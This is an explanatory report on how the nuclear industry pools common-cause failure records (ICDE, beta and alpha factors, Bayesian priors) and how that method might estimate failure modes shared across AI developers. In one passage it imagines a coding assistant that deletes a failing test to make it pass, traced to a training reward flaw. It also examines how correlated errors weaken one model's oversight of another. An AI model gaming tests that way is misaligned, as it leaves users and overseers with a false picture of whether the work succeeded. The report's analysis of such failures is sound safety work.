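# Pooling failure incidents across AI developers to estimate shared failure modes

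## Why failures with a shared cause have to be counted across organisations

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components, at once or within a short time, as the direct result of one shared cause. Reliability engineers worry about these failures because they defeat redundancy, the practice of having several components that can do the same job in case one fails. For example, a nuclear power plant keeps more than one emergency diesel generator and more than one cooling water pump. But if a technician follows a faulty instruction and sets the pressure switch on every pump to the same wrong value, the spare pumps will not help.

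Failures with a shared cause are rare in nuclear power. A single plant, a single company and often a whole country will have too few to estimate how likely they are, so since the 1990s several countries have combined their records in the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), which operates under the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a body of the OECD. The ICDE is a pool, meaning a collection of records that several organisations contribute under common rules. The records cover both incidents and the hours or uses in which incidents could have happened.

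Companies that develop AI systems have a related problem. They train similar systems by similar methods, and their customers may use one company's system to check or substitute for another's. No developer can tell from its own records how often these systems fail for the same reason. The nuclear method is one way to estimate this, though it is an imperfect fit for AI.

### Two pumps

Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough on its own, and each fails to start once in every 100 times the plant calls for it. If the failures are independent, so that one pump failing makes the other no more likely to fail, then both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 times. Adding the second pump therefore makes the system a hundred times more reliable.

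Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures come from causes that strike both pumps together. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor, written β: the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If p is the probability that one pump fails on demand, then βp is the shared part and (1 − β)p is the part that each pump has to itself. Both pumps fail if a shared cause strikes, or if each happens to fail separately:

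P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.0005 and the second about 0.00009. The sum is 0.00059, or roughly 6 in 10,000. Nineteen in twenty pump failures are still independent, but the system is only about 17 times less likely to fail than a single pump. When both pumps are down, a shared cause is responsible about 85% of the time.

The obvious response is to buy a third pump. It does much less than one would hope.

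| Beta factor | Both of two pumps fail, per 10,000 demands | All of three pumps fail, per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

The third pump cuts the risk by a factor of a hundred if the pumps share no causes of failure, but by only about 15% at a beta factor of 5%. Jones (2025), in the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, writes that redundancy cannot reduce the probability of total failure below the probability of a common-cause failure. Jones adds that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, which would put most systems in the fourth row of the table.

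Measured values can be lower. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that, when motor-driven pumps fail to start in American nuclear plants, about one failure event in a hundred disables both pumps of a pair. A double failure counts against each pump, so this is about 2% of either pump's failures. That still triples the risk of losing both. They also found that the shared fraction varies widely by type of component. The starting estimates for strainers are two to three times higher than the general one, and those for pumps are 40 to 70% lower. Shared failures therefore have to be counted for each type of component, because a beta factor for pumps can't be used for strainers and a rule of thumb like Jones's tenth will sometimes be badly off.

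The beta factor is also crude, because it assumes that every shared cause disables the whole group, when a real cause might disable only two pumps out of four. Nuclear analysts mostly use more detailed models for this reason. The argument for pooling needs only the two-pump case, where the distinction disappears because any shared failure disables both pumps.

### What there is to count

Before analysts can count failures, they have to agree on which ones to group together. A failure mode is a way of failing. A pump that does not start and a pump that starts and then stops have failed in different modes, and an analyst who counts them together will not learn how often either mode occurs.

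Analysts count common-cause failures within a group, which is a set of similar components exposed to the same causes. The two pumps above form a group of size two. The nuclear exchange defines a group fairly strictly, as similar components that perform the same function in the same system of the same plant.

A coupling factor is something the members of a group have in common that lets one cause reach several of them, such as a design, a supplier or a procedure. It is easy to confuse with the cause. In the case of the pressure switches, the cause is a wrong value in an instruction, and the coupling factor is that the technician used the same instruction for every pump. The distinction is useful because an operator can weaken a coupling factor without knowing which cause will come next. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*,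 note that the same people often carry out the same procedure on all the components in a group. They suggest dividing test and maintenance work among different staff, which would protect against many mistakes that have not yet been made.

Finally, the denominator of a failure rate is exposure, the amount of use or observation time in which failures could have occurred. Ten failures in a thousand demands and ten in a million look the same in a list of incidents.

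### Why one organisation sees too little

An operator can measure the ordinary failure rate of its pumps on its own. Suppose it owns ten pairs of the pumps described above and tests each pump once a month. In ten years it will run 2,400 individual tests and see about 24 failures, which is enough for a decent estimate of p.

The operator's own record is too short to estimate the rate of shared failures. The same ten years contain 1,200 tests of a pair, and at a beta factor of 5%, a shared cause disables both pumps in one paired test out of 2,000. The operator should therefore expect 0.6 such events and is slightly more likely than not to see none. If it saw none and relied only on its own record, it would conclude that its pumps were independent and put the risk of losing both at 1 in 10,000, when the true figure is 6 in 10,000.

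Real plants are in a similar position. Chatri and colleagues put the frequency of events in the nuclear exchange at about 0.010 per group per year, so someone watching a single group would wait roughly a century for one. That count includes events in which components were only degraded. Complete failures, in which every member of the group fails, are less than a tenth as common, at about one in 1,200 group-years (a group-year is one group watched for one year).

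An operator that watches 20 groups for ten years and sees no complete failure has 200 group-years of experience. By a standard statistical rule, zero events in n group-years are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to about 3/n, which here is one failure in 67 group-years. That is about 18 times the rate in the pooled data, so the operator cannot tell from its own record whether its plant is very good or has a worryingly high failure rate.

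Even with all their operators' data combined, most countries have too few common-cause failures for a meaningful analysis, according to NEA's *ICDE Project Report* (2025), while the combined data of several countries are sufficient for more rigorous work. The United States has more reactors than any other country, but its database recorded only 13 common-cause events from 2017 to 2020, two of them complete failures, compared with 164 events from 1997 to 2001. Ma and colleagues regard this decline as one of the biggest difficulties for future estimates. As plants become safer, a single country's data provide less information about the failures that remain.

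Pooling a year of data from each of a hundred plants gives as many group-years as watching one plant for a century, but the plants have different suppliers, maintenance habits and regulators. The pooled rate therefore describes any one plant only to the extent that the plants are alike.

### Two questions about AI developers

AI researchers already reason about redundancy, mostly within a single system. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques used together, each of which fails with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together once in ten cases, and nine of the techniques add no protection. If we add a beta factor of 5% to this example, meaning that 5% of each technique's failures come from a cause that makes all ten fail,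 they fail together once in 200 cases, which is far closer to the perfectly correlated case than to the independent one.

Dung and Mai use "failure mode" for a condition under which a technique may fail. In the engineering usage adopted above, a failure mode is the way something fails. A shared failure mode is then a way of failing that is present, with the same cause, in the systems of two or more AI developers. Asking how common shared failure modes are combines two questions that need different data.

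The same failure can turn up at several developers at different times. Suppose a developer finds that its coding assistant, when told to make a failing test pass, sometimes deletes the test. Eight months later, a second developer finds the same behaviour in its own assistant and traces it to the same flaw in how it rewarded the system during training. Even if nobody was relying on one assistant to back up the other, the recurrence matters because the second developer could have been warned, and because a flaw that appears twice is more likely to lie in a common training method than in one company's carelessness. A regulator would want to know which it was before deciding whether to write to one company or all of them.

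The other question is whether several developers' systems fail together. This is common-cause failure in the strict sense, and it matters when someone uses one system as a backup for another.

The leading example is the use of one language model to check another's output. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes this as now a default method of oversight, with models grading benchmarks, filtering training text, supplying reward signals and monitoring deployed systems. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the beta factor to an auditing model and an audited one, in place of the two pumps. Suppose each misses a certain kind of fault 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, 1% of such faults get past both. As the correlation between the misses rises from zero to one, that figure rises linearly to 10%, at which point the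 auditor catches none of the faults the audited model misses.

Adding more auditors with the same underpinnings quickly reduces the chance that all of them miss a problem for separate reasons, but not the chance that they all miss it for a shared reason. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a shared cause makes every such auditor miss with certainty. If it only makes a miss more likely, another auditor may still catch the problem.

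A customer who keeps a second supplier in case the first one's service goes down should look for coupling factors such as a common cloud host or common software, and it hardly matters whether the two models make similar mistakes. If the fallback is meant to catch wrong answers, the second system will receive the tasks on which the first one failed, so the customer needs to know its accuracy on those tasks rather than its average accuracy. Its accuracy on them is likely to be lower. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), about 5% of the problems on a mathematics test were missed by all 67 models tested, so none of those models would have helped as a fallback on those problems. Choosing a different company's product does not guarantee independent errors, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also stresses. Both *Great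 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among more capable models.

The comparison with nuclear plants fits less well here. Both pumps of a pair stand in the same building and belong to the same owner, who will certainly notice if neither starts. The operator's only difficulty is that this happens so seldom. Two AI developers each hold half of the record. Even with unlimited data on its own model's failures, a developer cannot know whether a competitor's model would have failed on the same task unless it runs the task through that model as well. Exposure also has to be counted differently. The denominator for recurrence is the use that each developer's system received, but for joint failure it is the number of occasions on which somebody depended on both systems. The customer is better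 placed than either developer to count those occasions.

The two questions are still connected because faults can lie dormant. The nuclear exchange defines a common-cause failure in terms of fault states that exist simultaneously or nearly so, and a fault state can exist long before anyone sees its effects. If a technician gives two pumps the same wrong setting, both have failed from that day, even if the plant does not need either until spring. A weakness in an AI model likewise persists until the developer repairs or replaces the model. Suppose one developer discovers a flaw in March and another discovers the same flaw in November. Both systems may have had it all year, in which case a customer who used one to check the other had less protection than it supposed. Or the first developer may have fixed its model in April and the second may have introduced the flaw in a new release in October,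 in which case the two systems were never vulnerable together. To distinguish these cases, an analyst needs to know when the weakness began and ended in each system, and the discovery date is a poor substitute.

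## How nuclear plants record and pool common-cause failures

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) General Coding Guidelines* (2012) are a manual for turning a plant's account of a failure into a standard record. In one example, three check valves, which let fluid through in only one direction, all failed to open in the line that carries steam to a turbine. Investigators found similar damage inside each valve, where an unsteady flow of steam had hammered the disc against its seat. They attributed the damage to inadequate design, and the plant replaced the damaged parts and began a design review.

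### From the plant to the pool

A nuclear plant in the United States sends its failure data to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that runs a reporting system for its members. The plant may also file a licensee event report with its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory read both sources for failures with a shared cause and code them for the NRC's common-cause failure database. They do this separately for each reactor unit, according to the NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*. A unit is one reactor with its own safety systems, and many sites have two or more.

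The NRC also represents the United States in the ICDE. Several countries started the exchange in 1994, and an NEA safety committee approved it in 1997. It now has nine members: Canada, Czechia, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. Most take part through their nuclear regulator. Each country has a national coordinator, who submits its records and sits on the board that sets the rules. The board employs an operating agent to run the database and check the submissions. The engineering firm AFRY has been the operating agent from the beginning, according to the ICDE Project's *Project introduction*. A country can see the pooled records only for the components and years for which it has contributed its own.

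### What goes into an event record

An analyst would code the three valves roughly as follows.

| Field | What the analyst enters | The three valves |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | The function that the components did not perform | Failure to open |
| Impairment | The state of each component: failed, degraded, incipient or working | Failed, failed, failed |
| Cause | One of nine codes, such as design, human action, inadequate procedure or internal wear | Design |
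| Coupling factor | What the components had in common in their hardware, operation or environment | Hardware, probably the design of the system |
| Detection | How staff found each failure | A test, or a real demand for steam |
| Dates | When staff found each failure and, if known, how long it had existed | One date for each valve |
| Corrective action | What the plant did to prevent a recurrence | A design change, if the review leads to one |

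"Incipient" means that the component still works but has a defect that would degrade it if nobody acted. The category matters because the exchange collects not only strict common-cause failures but any event in which a shared cause has impaired at least two components, even slightly. If one pump fails and the plant replaces the same part in the other pumps as a precaution, analysts code the others as incipient and add the event to the pool. In about four-fifths of the events now in the database, no more than one component had failed completely.

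Countries also have to define equipment the same way, so the guidelines set a component boundary for each type. A centrifugal pump, for example, includes its motor and circuit breaker, but not a control circuit that also commands other equipment. If a shared control circuit fails, the pumps will stop, but a risk analyst who knows about the circuit can model its failure directly. A country that counted these cases as pump failures would make its pumps look less reliable than other countries' pumps.

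Analysts normally leave out impairments that are more than two test intervals apart, and they give less weight to failures in different test cycles than to failures in the same one. If they can establish when the faults arose, they use that timing instead of the date of discovery. In one of the manual's examples, workers fitted temporary strainers to several pipelines while commissioning a plant and never removed them. Staff found them during refuelling outages a year apart, but analysts treat the failures as simultaneous because the mistakes all date from commissioning. The two AI developers who discover the same flaw in March and November present the same dormant-fault problem. The nuclear exchange handles it by recording how long each fault had existed in a separate field.

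### Groups in which nothing failed

Event records alone can't give a failure rate, because they leave out exposure. Members therefore also file a record for every group of components they observe, even if none has failed. The exchange calls each group an observed population. The record gives the number of components, their manufacturer and boundary, how often staff test them, and whether the tests happen in one session or at staggered times. It also gives the first and last day of observation, from which analysts calculate the group-years. Most of these records describe groups that had no common-cause failure, and those groups supply most of the group-years in the rate's denominator.

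Nine of the pool's events are "cross-component" failures, in which one cause impaired different types of equipment, often through the electrical supply. The pool has no observed populations for these events, so their total observation time is zero. Engineers can learn from the descriptions but can't calculate how often such failures happen.

The population record also has a field for independent failures, in which a component failed by itself. Analysts need this number to calculate the share of failures that have a common cause. It is one of the weaker numbers in the system because a country may enter a real count, an average over similar plants, or an estimate from a generic failure rate. If a plant tests two pumps monthly for ten years and the generic failure probability is 1 in 100 per test, the estimate is 0.01 × 2 × 120, or 2.4 failures, whether the pumps actually failed six times or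 never. A common-cause share calculated from this entry therefore partly reflects the national average.

### Judgement and checking

Reports from plants often leave it unclear whether two failures had the same cause. In one of the manual's harder cases, a loose fitting led to water in one pump's lubricating oil, and a missing ring in a different fitting caused a severe seal leak on another pump. Poor training might explain both failures if the plant had a history of trouble with fittings, though they look separate. Analysts record their confidence in a shared cause as high, medium or low, and the guidelines list this case as low.

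When a report lacks information, analysts assume the more serious case by default. If it doesn't mention causes, they code high confidence in a shared cause. If it is vague about how badly a component was impaired, they code a complete failure. This is sensible for a safety regulator, but poorly written reports therefore raise the estimated rate of common-cause failure.

For each record, the operating agent verifies that the national coordinator has followed the guidelines, and then the two verify together that the data are correct. Every participant must also submit a formal statement that its data are complete. Chatri and colleagues conclude that one may expect the data to be complete and accurate.

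Possible gaps in reporting are a reason to be a little less confident. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Lessons Learnt from Common-Cause Failures of Batteries* (2026) covers 85 events from 1980 to 2019 but cautions that the data are not necessarily complete for each country throughout that period. A gap does no harm if the country's declared observation time leaves out the same years, but an event that goes unreported within that time does. Chatri and colleagues acknowledge that a minor impairment may be reportable in one country and not in another.

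Countries normally file a separate record for each unit, so failures that affected two units provide a rough test of how consistently events are recorded. In the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Multi-Unit Common-Cause Failure Events* (2022), the paired records seldom differed on the cause or the coupling factor, but they differed on the method of detection often enough to have a large effect on the statistics. Some of these differences may be real, because a test at one unit can prompt an inspection at the other.

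### What the pool contains in 2026

The members operate 202 reactor units, about 48% of the world's total. By March 2026 they had contributed 2,197 events, including 173 complete failures, from 209,430 group-years. Chatri and colleagues give the counts by component, and the rates in the last two columns are calculated from those counts.

| Component | Events | Complete failures | Group-years | Group-years per event | Group-years per complete failure |
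|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 2,197 | 173 | 209,430 | 95 | 1,211 |
| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 40,242 | 87 | 838 |
| Diesel generators | 394 | 36 | 7,259 | 18 | 202 |
| Heat exchangers | 59 | 4 | 16,997 | 288 | 4,249 |
| Digital control equipment | 10 | 5 | 59 | 6 | 12 |

Pumps have the most events, but the members have observed them for more than five times as long as diesel generators. Per group-year, diesels have nearly five times as many common-cause events as pumps and about four times as many complete failures.

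The last row, digital instrumentation and control equipment, is the closest nuclear case to AI. This equipment reads a plant's sensors and sends commands to its machinery, and several redundant channels may run the same software. Half of its ten recorded events were complete failures, compared with 8% in the pool as a whole. We would expect a high share from identical software, since a bug that makes one copy fail will do the same to every other copy that receives the same input. But ten events are very few, and engineers may be more likely to notice and report the worst ones.

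The rate is much less reliable. Taken at face value, it would mean that digital equipment fails completely about a hundred times as often as the average component. Chance alone would not explain this difference. With five failures in 59 group-years, the 95% confidence interval runs from one failure in 36 group-years to one in 5, and even the low end is more than thirty times the average rate.

The denominator of 59 group-years is more likely to be the problem. Spread over 202 reactors, it comes to less than four months each, which seems far too little even if only some of the reactors use digital equipment. If countries began with the systems they knew had failed and have yet to add the ones that worked, the calculated rate will be much too high. The exchange's members plan to draw qualitative lessons from these events, which seems right.

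### How long it takes

The pool grows slowly. When Stiller, Chatri and colleagues (2024) described it in an earlier conference paper, also called *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, it held 2,173 events from 208,401 group-years. In the following two years the members added 24 events, one of them a complete failure, and 1,029 group-years, but the digital entries did not change. The added group-years come to only about two and a half per reactor per year, although the pool covers more than a dozen types of equipment, so countries evidently submit much of their experience late.

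Adding a new type of component takes longer still. Before exchanging data, the members draft a guideline, comment on it, test it on a small collection of data and approve it. The exchange usually begins 1.5 to 2 years after the first draft, and a public report follows 2 to 4 years after that. Even an update can be slow. The Nuclear Energy Agency's safety committee approved the battery report in December 2022, but the agency didn't publish it until April 2026, more than six years after the last events it covers.

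Members can use the database in the meantime, so the delay mainly affects outsiders. The delay is also tolerable for equipment that stays in service for decades. AI developers replace their models far more often, so a report published on this schedule would describe systems no longer in use.

The central budget is a smaller obstacle than the national work. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* lists the budget as €155,000 a year. Analysts in each country need more detailed data than plants make public, and they have to keep collecting it for decades. Members have kept this up so far. The project's ninth phase ends in December 2026, and a tenth, from January 2027 to December 2030, is in preparation.

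### What the members learned

The finding that Chatri and colleagues emphasise most is that human actions in design and operation, not manufacturing defects, are the dominant causes of complete failures. They doubt that anyone would have discovered this without combining detailed data from many plants.

Some of the evidence comes from a study of mistakes people made before the equipment was needed, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position or calibrating an instrument wrongly. The Nuclear Energy Agency counts 51 complete failures of this kind, equal to three in ten of all the complete failures now in the pool. "Human action in design and operation" is a broad category, so it would be surprising if it explained only a few failures. The contrast with manufacturing is more useful. Buying pumps from two manufacturers gives a plant some protection against a defective batch, but the same technician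 can still set all the pumps wrongly.

The most common root cause also differed with severity. Across all the battery events it was deficient design, but among the most severe ones it was deficient procedures that contributed to human error. The ICDE Project's *Collection and Analysis of Intersystem Common Cause Failure Events* found the same pattern in a different set of events.

A plausible explanation is that many design faults cause slow and uneven deterioration, so a routine test reveals the first weak component while the others still work, whereas a wrong procedure can disable every component in one afternoon. Stiller and colleagues report that the less severe battery events did tend to develop slowly. However, the numbers are small, since only about seven of the 85 battery events were severe, all of them before 1999.

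The intersystem study also shows that systems deliberately built to differ can still fail from a shared cause. It examined 25 events, about 1.4% of the database at the time, in which one cause affected more than one group of components. Two systems may use different pumps and valves but the same type of circuit breaker. An engineer who compares only the pumps and valves will conclude that the systems are diverse and overlook the breakers, which can stop both.

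### Failures that struck several units

Most events in the ICDE happened inside one unit. Members pool them because pumps in different units are similar enough for one unit's experience to inform the others. The ICDE is less useful for studying failures that affect several plants together. For AI developers, failures that affect several developers together are at least as important as those within one.

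The 2022 multi-unit study looked for such events. Countries file a separate record for each unit, so the working group had to work out which records described the same event. It looked through events that earlier workshops had marked, searched the descriptions for words such as "multi" and "fleet", and asked countries for further cases. It collected 192 records and combined them into 87 multi-unit events.

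Seventy-one of the 87 events each happened at a single site. In 57 of these, the units had a design, a procedure or an organisation in common. In the other 14, they had a physical connection or a shared environment. These 14 tended to be worse. Four were complete failures, compared with five of the other 73 events. In three of the four, fish, ice or other debris blocked the cooling-water intake. In the fourth, divers doing maintenance let air into the water supply, which stopped the service water pumps of both units.

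The remaining 16 were "fleet" events, in which the same thing went wrong at two to five different sites. For example, when a manufacturer stopped making a grease, several plants switched to an unsuitable substitute. The sites were not physically connected, and no plant relied on another's pumps as a backup. A risk analyst would therefore normally leave such events out of a model of any one site, as the Nuclear Energy Agency notes. They are useful as warnings to other plants, and are the nuclear counterpart of the same flaw appearing at two AI developers. About two-thirds of the fleet events occurred within a year, so a warning would have had to reach other plants much faster than a published report does. The true number is probably higher than 16, because the working group did not search specifically for fleet events.

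The NRC searched its own database more narrowly, only for events close together in time at units on the same site. It found 10 among the 341 events from 1989 to 2021, and six of those 10 involved the strainers that keep debris out of cooling water. The NRC concludes that shared causes usually link components in different units less strongly than components in the same system. Until it has better estimates, it tells its analysts to assume the link is a tenth as strong.

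The figure of 10 in 341 looks lower than the international one partly because it compares events with single-unit records. The 10 cross-unit events account for 28 of the 341 records, or 8%. In the international study, the 192 records were about 11% of the roughly 1,800 then in the database.

Both searches would also have missed failures that affected only one component at each of several plants, because they began with databases that normally admit an event only if it impaired at least two components of the same group. Suppose the unsuitable grease had seized one pump at each of ten plants. Every plant would have counted one independent failure, and no search through common-cause events would have found the grease. The NRC acknowledges that it could not identify individual failures at separate units that had a common cause. Operators can tolerate this gap because they depend on the pumps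 at their own plants. For AI it would be a serious defect, since a failure mode shared by ten developers could easily look like one isolated failure at each of them.

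## How event reports become failure probabilities

Suppose a plant tests three identical pumps and two fail to start. The third starts, but it has the same kind of damage, and nobody can tell whether it would have started on another day. An analyst estimating how often two pumps fail together, and how often three do, has to decide whether to count this event as a failure of two pumps or of three.

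When two pumps have failed and a third may have, analysts usually count the event partly as a double failure and partly as a triple failure. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) gives the example of an analyst who puts the probability that the third pump had failed at 0.1. The event then has a 0.9 probability of being a double failure, written as (0, 1, 0), where the three places stand for one, two and three failed pumps. It has a 0.1 probability of being a triple failure, written as (0, 0, 1). The weighted average of the two is (0, 0.9, 0.1), which is called the event's impact vector. A full vector also has a place for zero failures, which would be 0 here because at least two pumps certainly failed.

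### From codes to weights

Analysts convert the codes in an event record into numbers. The American rules, set out in the manual *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (Wierman, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 2007), use three weights. The first measures how badly each component was impaired, from 0 (working) to 1 (complete failure). The second measures how close together the failures were in time, and the third measures how confident the analyst is that they had the same cause. The ICDE's members are preparing their own guidance on estimating probabilities, and Chatri and colleagues report that it gives no grounds for recommending different values.

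Analysts multiply the weights for timing and cause to get the probability that an event was one shared failure and not several unrelated ones. For example, the American database contains a 1998 event in a group of two components, with the impact vector (1.8, 0.1). This vector results if both components failed and the combined weight was 0.1. The second number is the 0.1 probability that there was one double failure, and the first is the 0.9 probability that there were two separate single failures, multiplied by two.

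Impairment weights are harder to combine. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) lists an event in which one of a plant's five diesel generators failed because of inadequate maintenance. The other four were slightly impaired, and each received a weight of 0.1. The standard calculation treats these four as independent, so the chance that all five would have failed is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

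It is strange to assume that the four impaired generators would fail independently in a common-cause failure. The same maintenance impaired all four, so if one of them would have failed in an emergency, the others probably would have too. If the four always failed or worked together, the chance of losing all five generators would be one in ten, a thousand times higher than if they failed independently. The expected number of failed generators is 1.4 in both cases.

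Analysts in Sweden, Finland and Germany use a different set of rules for the ICDE's records, described in *Update of the Common Cause Failure Reliability Data Book* (Håkansson and Johanson, 2022). If more than one component failed completely, the analysts take the most pessimistic reading that the codes allow. If at most one failed completely and several others were impaired, as with the five generators, they take a milder reading based on how experts have tended to judge such cases. On average, the rules still give more pessimistic readings than the experts do.

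### The alpha-factor model

Once every event has an impact vector, analysts add the vectors up. In the alpha-factor model, the alpha factor αₖ is the fraction of failure events in a group that involve exactly k components:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here nₖ is the number of events in which k components failed, and m is the size of the group. Unlike the beta factor, the model counts events instead of component failures and keeps a separate fraction for each number of failed components.

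Ma and colleagues work through the case of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, using American data from 1997 to 2015. For groups of two, the database gives 442.91 independent failures. The common-cause events add another 12.262 single failures, because their impact vectors put some weight on only one pump having failed, and 7.2523 double failures. None of these is a whole number, partly because of the weights and partly because analysts have rescaled events from larger groups. The estimate is then

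α₂ = 7.2523 / (442.91 + 12.262 + 7.2523) = 0.0157

In other words, about one failure event in 64 disables both pumps.

### What the prior adds

Seven double failures are enough for a rough estimate, but many types of equipment have had one or none. If analysts used only the formula above, they would estimate a zero probability of shared failure for equipment with no recorded shared failures. They avoid this by starting from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they expect before looking at the equipment's own data. The generic prior comes from the American data for all component types combined.

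For a group of two, the prior is a beta distribution, which analysts apply by adding imaginary events to the real counts and recalculating the fraction. The prior in the pump example adds 10.246 single failures and 0.43452 double failures. The table shows the results for the pumps and for diesel generators that start but fail to take up their load. Degonish analyses the generators with a slightly newer prior.

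| | Single failures | Double failures | α₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pumps:** prior | 10.2 | 0.43 | 0.0407 |
| Observed | 455.2 | 7.25 | 0.0157 |
| Combined | 465.4 | 7.69 | 0.0162 |
| **Diesel generators:** prior | 22.4 | 0.47 | 0.0205 |
| Observed | 174.6 | 0.17 | 0.0010 |
| Combined | 197.0 | 0.64 | 0.0032 |

The prior barely changes the estimate for the pumps, although its mean is more than twice as high, but it more than triples the estimate for the diesel generators. The generator data contain only 0.17 of a double failure, from two ambiguous events, and the prior adds the equivalent of half an event. Nearly three-quarters of the numerator therefore comes from an assumption based on other kinds of equipment.

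This is a reasonable way to handle scarce data, because two ambiguous events are too little evidence to conclude that only one failure in a thousand disables both generators. But the 0.0032 figure mostly reflects what is typical of nuclear components in general. The two sources of information also overlap, because the events analysts used to derive the prior include the generators' own failures.

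Larger groups need several alpha factors that add up to one. Their prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories, and the arithmetic is the same. In groups of three, the pump data contain 7.5369 double and 3.4067 triple failures out of 688.16 events. The prior adds 0.83 double and 0.27 triple failures and raises the estimate for triple failures from 0.00495 to 0.00511.

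### Why the testing schedule matters

An alpha factor is only a fraction of failure events. To get the probability that a shared cause disables both pumps, analysts combine it with the total probability that one pump fails, Q. The formula depends on how the plant tests its pumps. If staff test the two pumps in rotation, say one at the start of the month and the other in the middle, and always check the second pump when the first one fails, then the probability is

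α₂ × Q

If they test both pumps in the same session, it is roughly twice as high:

2α₂ / (α₁ + 2α₂) × Q

For the hypothetical pump that fails once in 100 demands, an α₂ of 0.0162 gives a probability of 1.6 in 10,000 under the first formula and 3.2 in 10,000 under the second.

This is because the schedule affects how many failures staff find. In one round of tests, staff have one chance to find a fault in a single pump under either schedule. They have one chance to find a fault that affects both pumps if they test the pumps together, but two if they test them in rotation, because either test can reveal it. Staff therefore record twice as many double failures under rotation for the same underlying probability, and analysts have to correct for this. In a group of any size, the correction for a failure of k components is a factor of k.

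Håkansson and Johanson describe an alternative, the Nordic method, which estimates how often shared faults arise and multiplies that rate by how long they stay hidden. That time also depends on the testing schedule. If staff test each of two pumps monthly but in rotation, a fault that disables both can stay hidden for at most about two weeks.

American databases do not normally record whether a plant tested its equipment in rotation or simultaneously. Degonish could infer the schedule for diesel generators because plants' operating rules require staff to check the remaining generator within 24 hours of finding one inoperable, and plants test them in rotation so that backup power stays available. For generators that fail to start, the data contain one double failure and 145.4 single ones. A shared cause accounts for 0.7% of each generator's failure probability if these failures came from tests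 in rotation, and 1.4% if they came from simultaneous tests.

With the prior added, Degonish's formulas give a probability of 1.9 in 100,000 that a shared cause stops both generators from starting when tests are done in rotation, and 3.8 in 100,000 when they are simultaneous. But the paper's list of final probabilities gives about 1.9 in 100,000 for both. The calculation for simultaneous tests seems to have left out the factor of two in the paper's equation, which hides the difference between the two ways of testing that the paper is about.

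The ICDE avoids part of this problem by recording the testing schedule for each observed population. For the American data, Ma and colleagues warned in 2021 that mixing valves tested in rotation with valves tested together would give a wrong result for both. The generic prior does mix them. A pool of AI failures would have a similar problem if some developers searched for a given weakness every week and others only before a release.

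### Alpha factors for each cause

After an inspection finds a problem with a plant's work, such as a faulty maintenance procedure, the NRC estimates how much the problem raised the risk of an accident. Much of the increase often comes from the greater chance that the same mistake affected the backup equipment. The ordinary alpha factor is poorly suited to estimating this, as plant operators have pointed out, because it averages over every cause, including ones unrelated to the mistake.

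The causal alpha-factor model divides failures into five groups by cause (faults inside the component, design, environment, human action and other) and calculates an alpha factor for each group. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues reported in 2026 that the overall α₂ is 0.011, compared with 0.015 for design, 0.019 for human action and 0.035 for environment. The overall figure is a weighted average of all five groups, and the remaining two pull it down. These differences make sense because worn parts usually fail one at a time, while debris in the water reaches every pump.

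However, the method requires analysts to name a single cause for each failure. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) discusses a pump that failed because of high humidity. The humidity came from a steam leak and reached the pump's controls because maintenance staff had not sealed a cabinet properly. The database would normally record the most immediate cause, which is environmental, although an inspector would be more interested in the maintenance.

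Wishart and colleagues also found that the codes are inconsistent. In one case, the record of a common-cause event lists the cause as a construction or installation error, but the records of its two component failures both list an inadequate procedure. The cause is unknown for 437.6 independent failures but only two common-cause events. This is more likely because analysts investigate common-cause events more thoroughly, and so usually find a cause, than because unknown causes rarely produce more than one failure.

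Extreme environmental stress accounts for 21 common-cause events and 63.6 independent failures from 2006 to 2020, and its α₂ of 0.219 is about ten times the average. Wishart and colleagues would remove these events from the calculation. A storm that washes debris into a plant's water intake may shut down the reactor and block its pumps at the same time, so they argue that a risk model should treat the blocked pumps as a consequence of the storm rather than a random failure that could accompany any accident. This seems right, but removing the events would also lower the general alpha factors, so it is safe only if analysts add the storms back elsewhere in the model. Wishart and colleagues work for EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, and Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer. EPRI's members and Westinghouse's customers would benefit from lower estimates.

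The most serious objection is that there is too little data to divide by cause. Analysts often express uncertainty as an error factor, the ratio of a distribution's 95th percentile to its median. About a quarter of the published cause-specific estimates have error factors above 20. One in twenty has an error factor above 10,000, which makes it useless to an inspector because it could be 10,000 times too low. Wishart and colleagues recommend dropping every estimate with an error factor above 20 and using expert judgement where a model requires a value.

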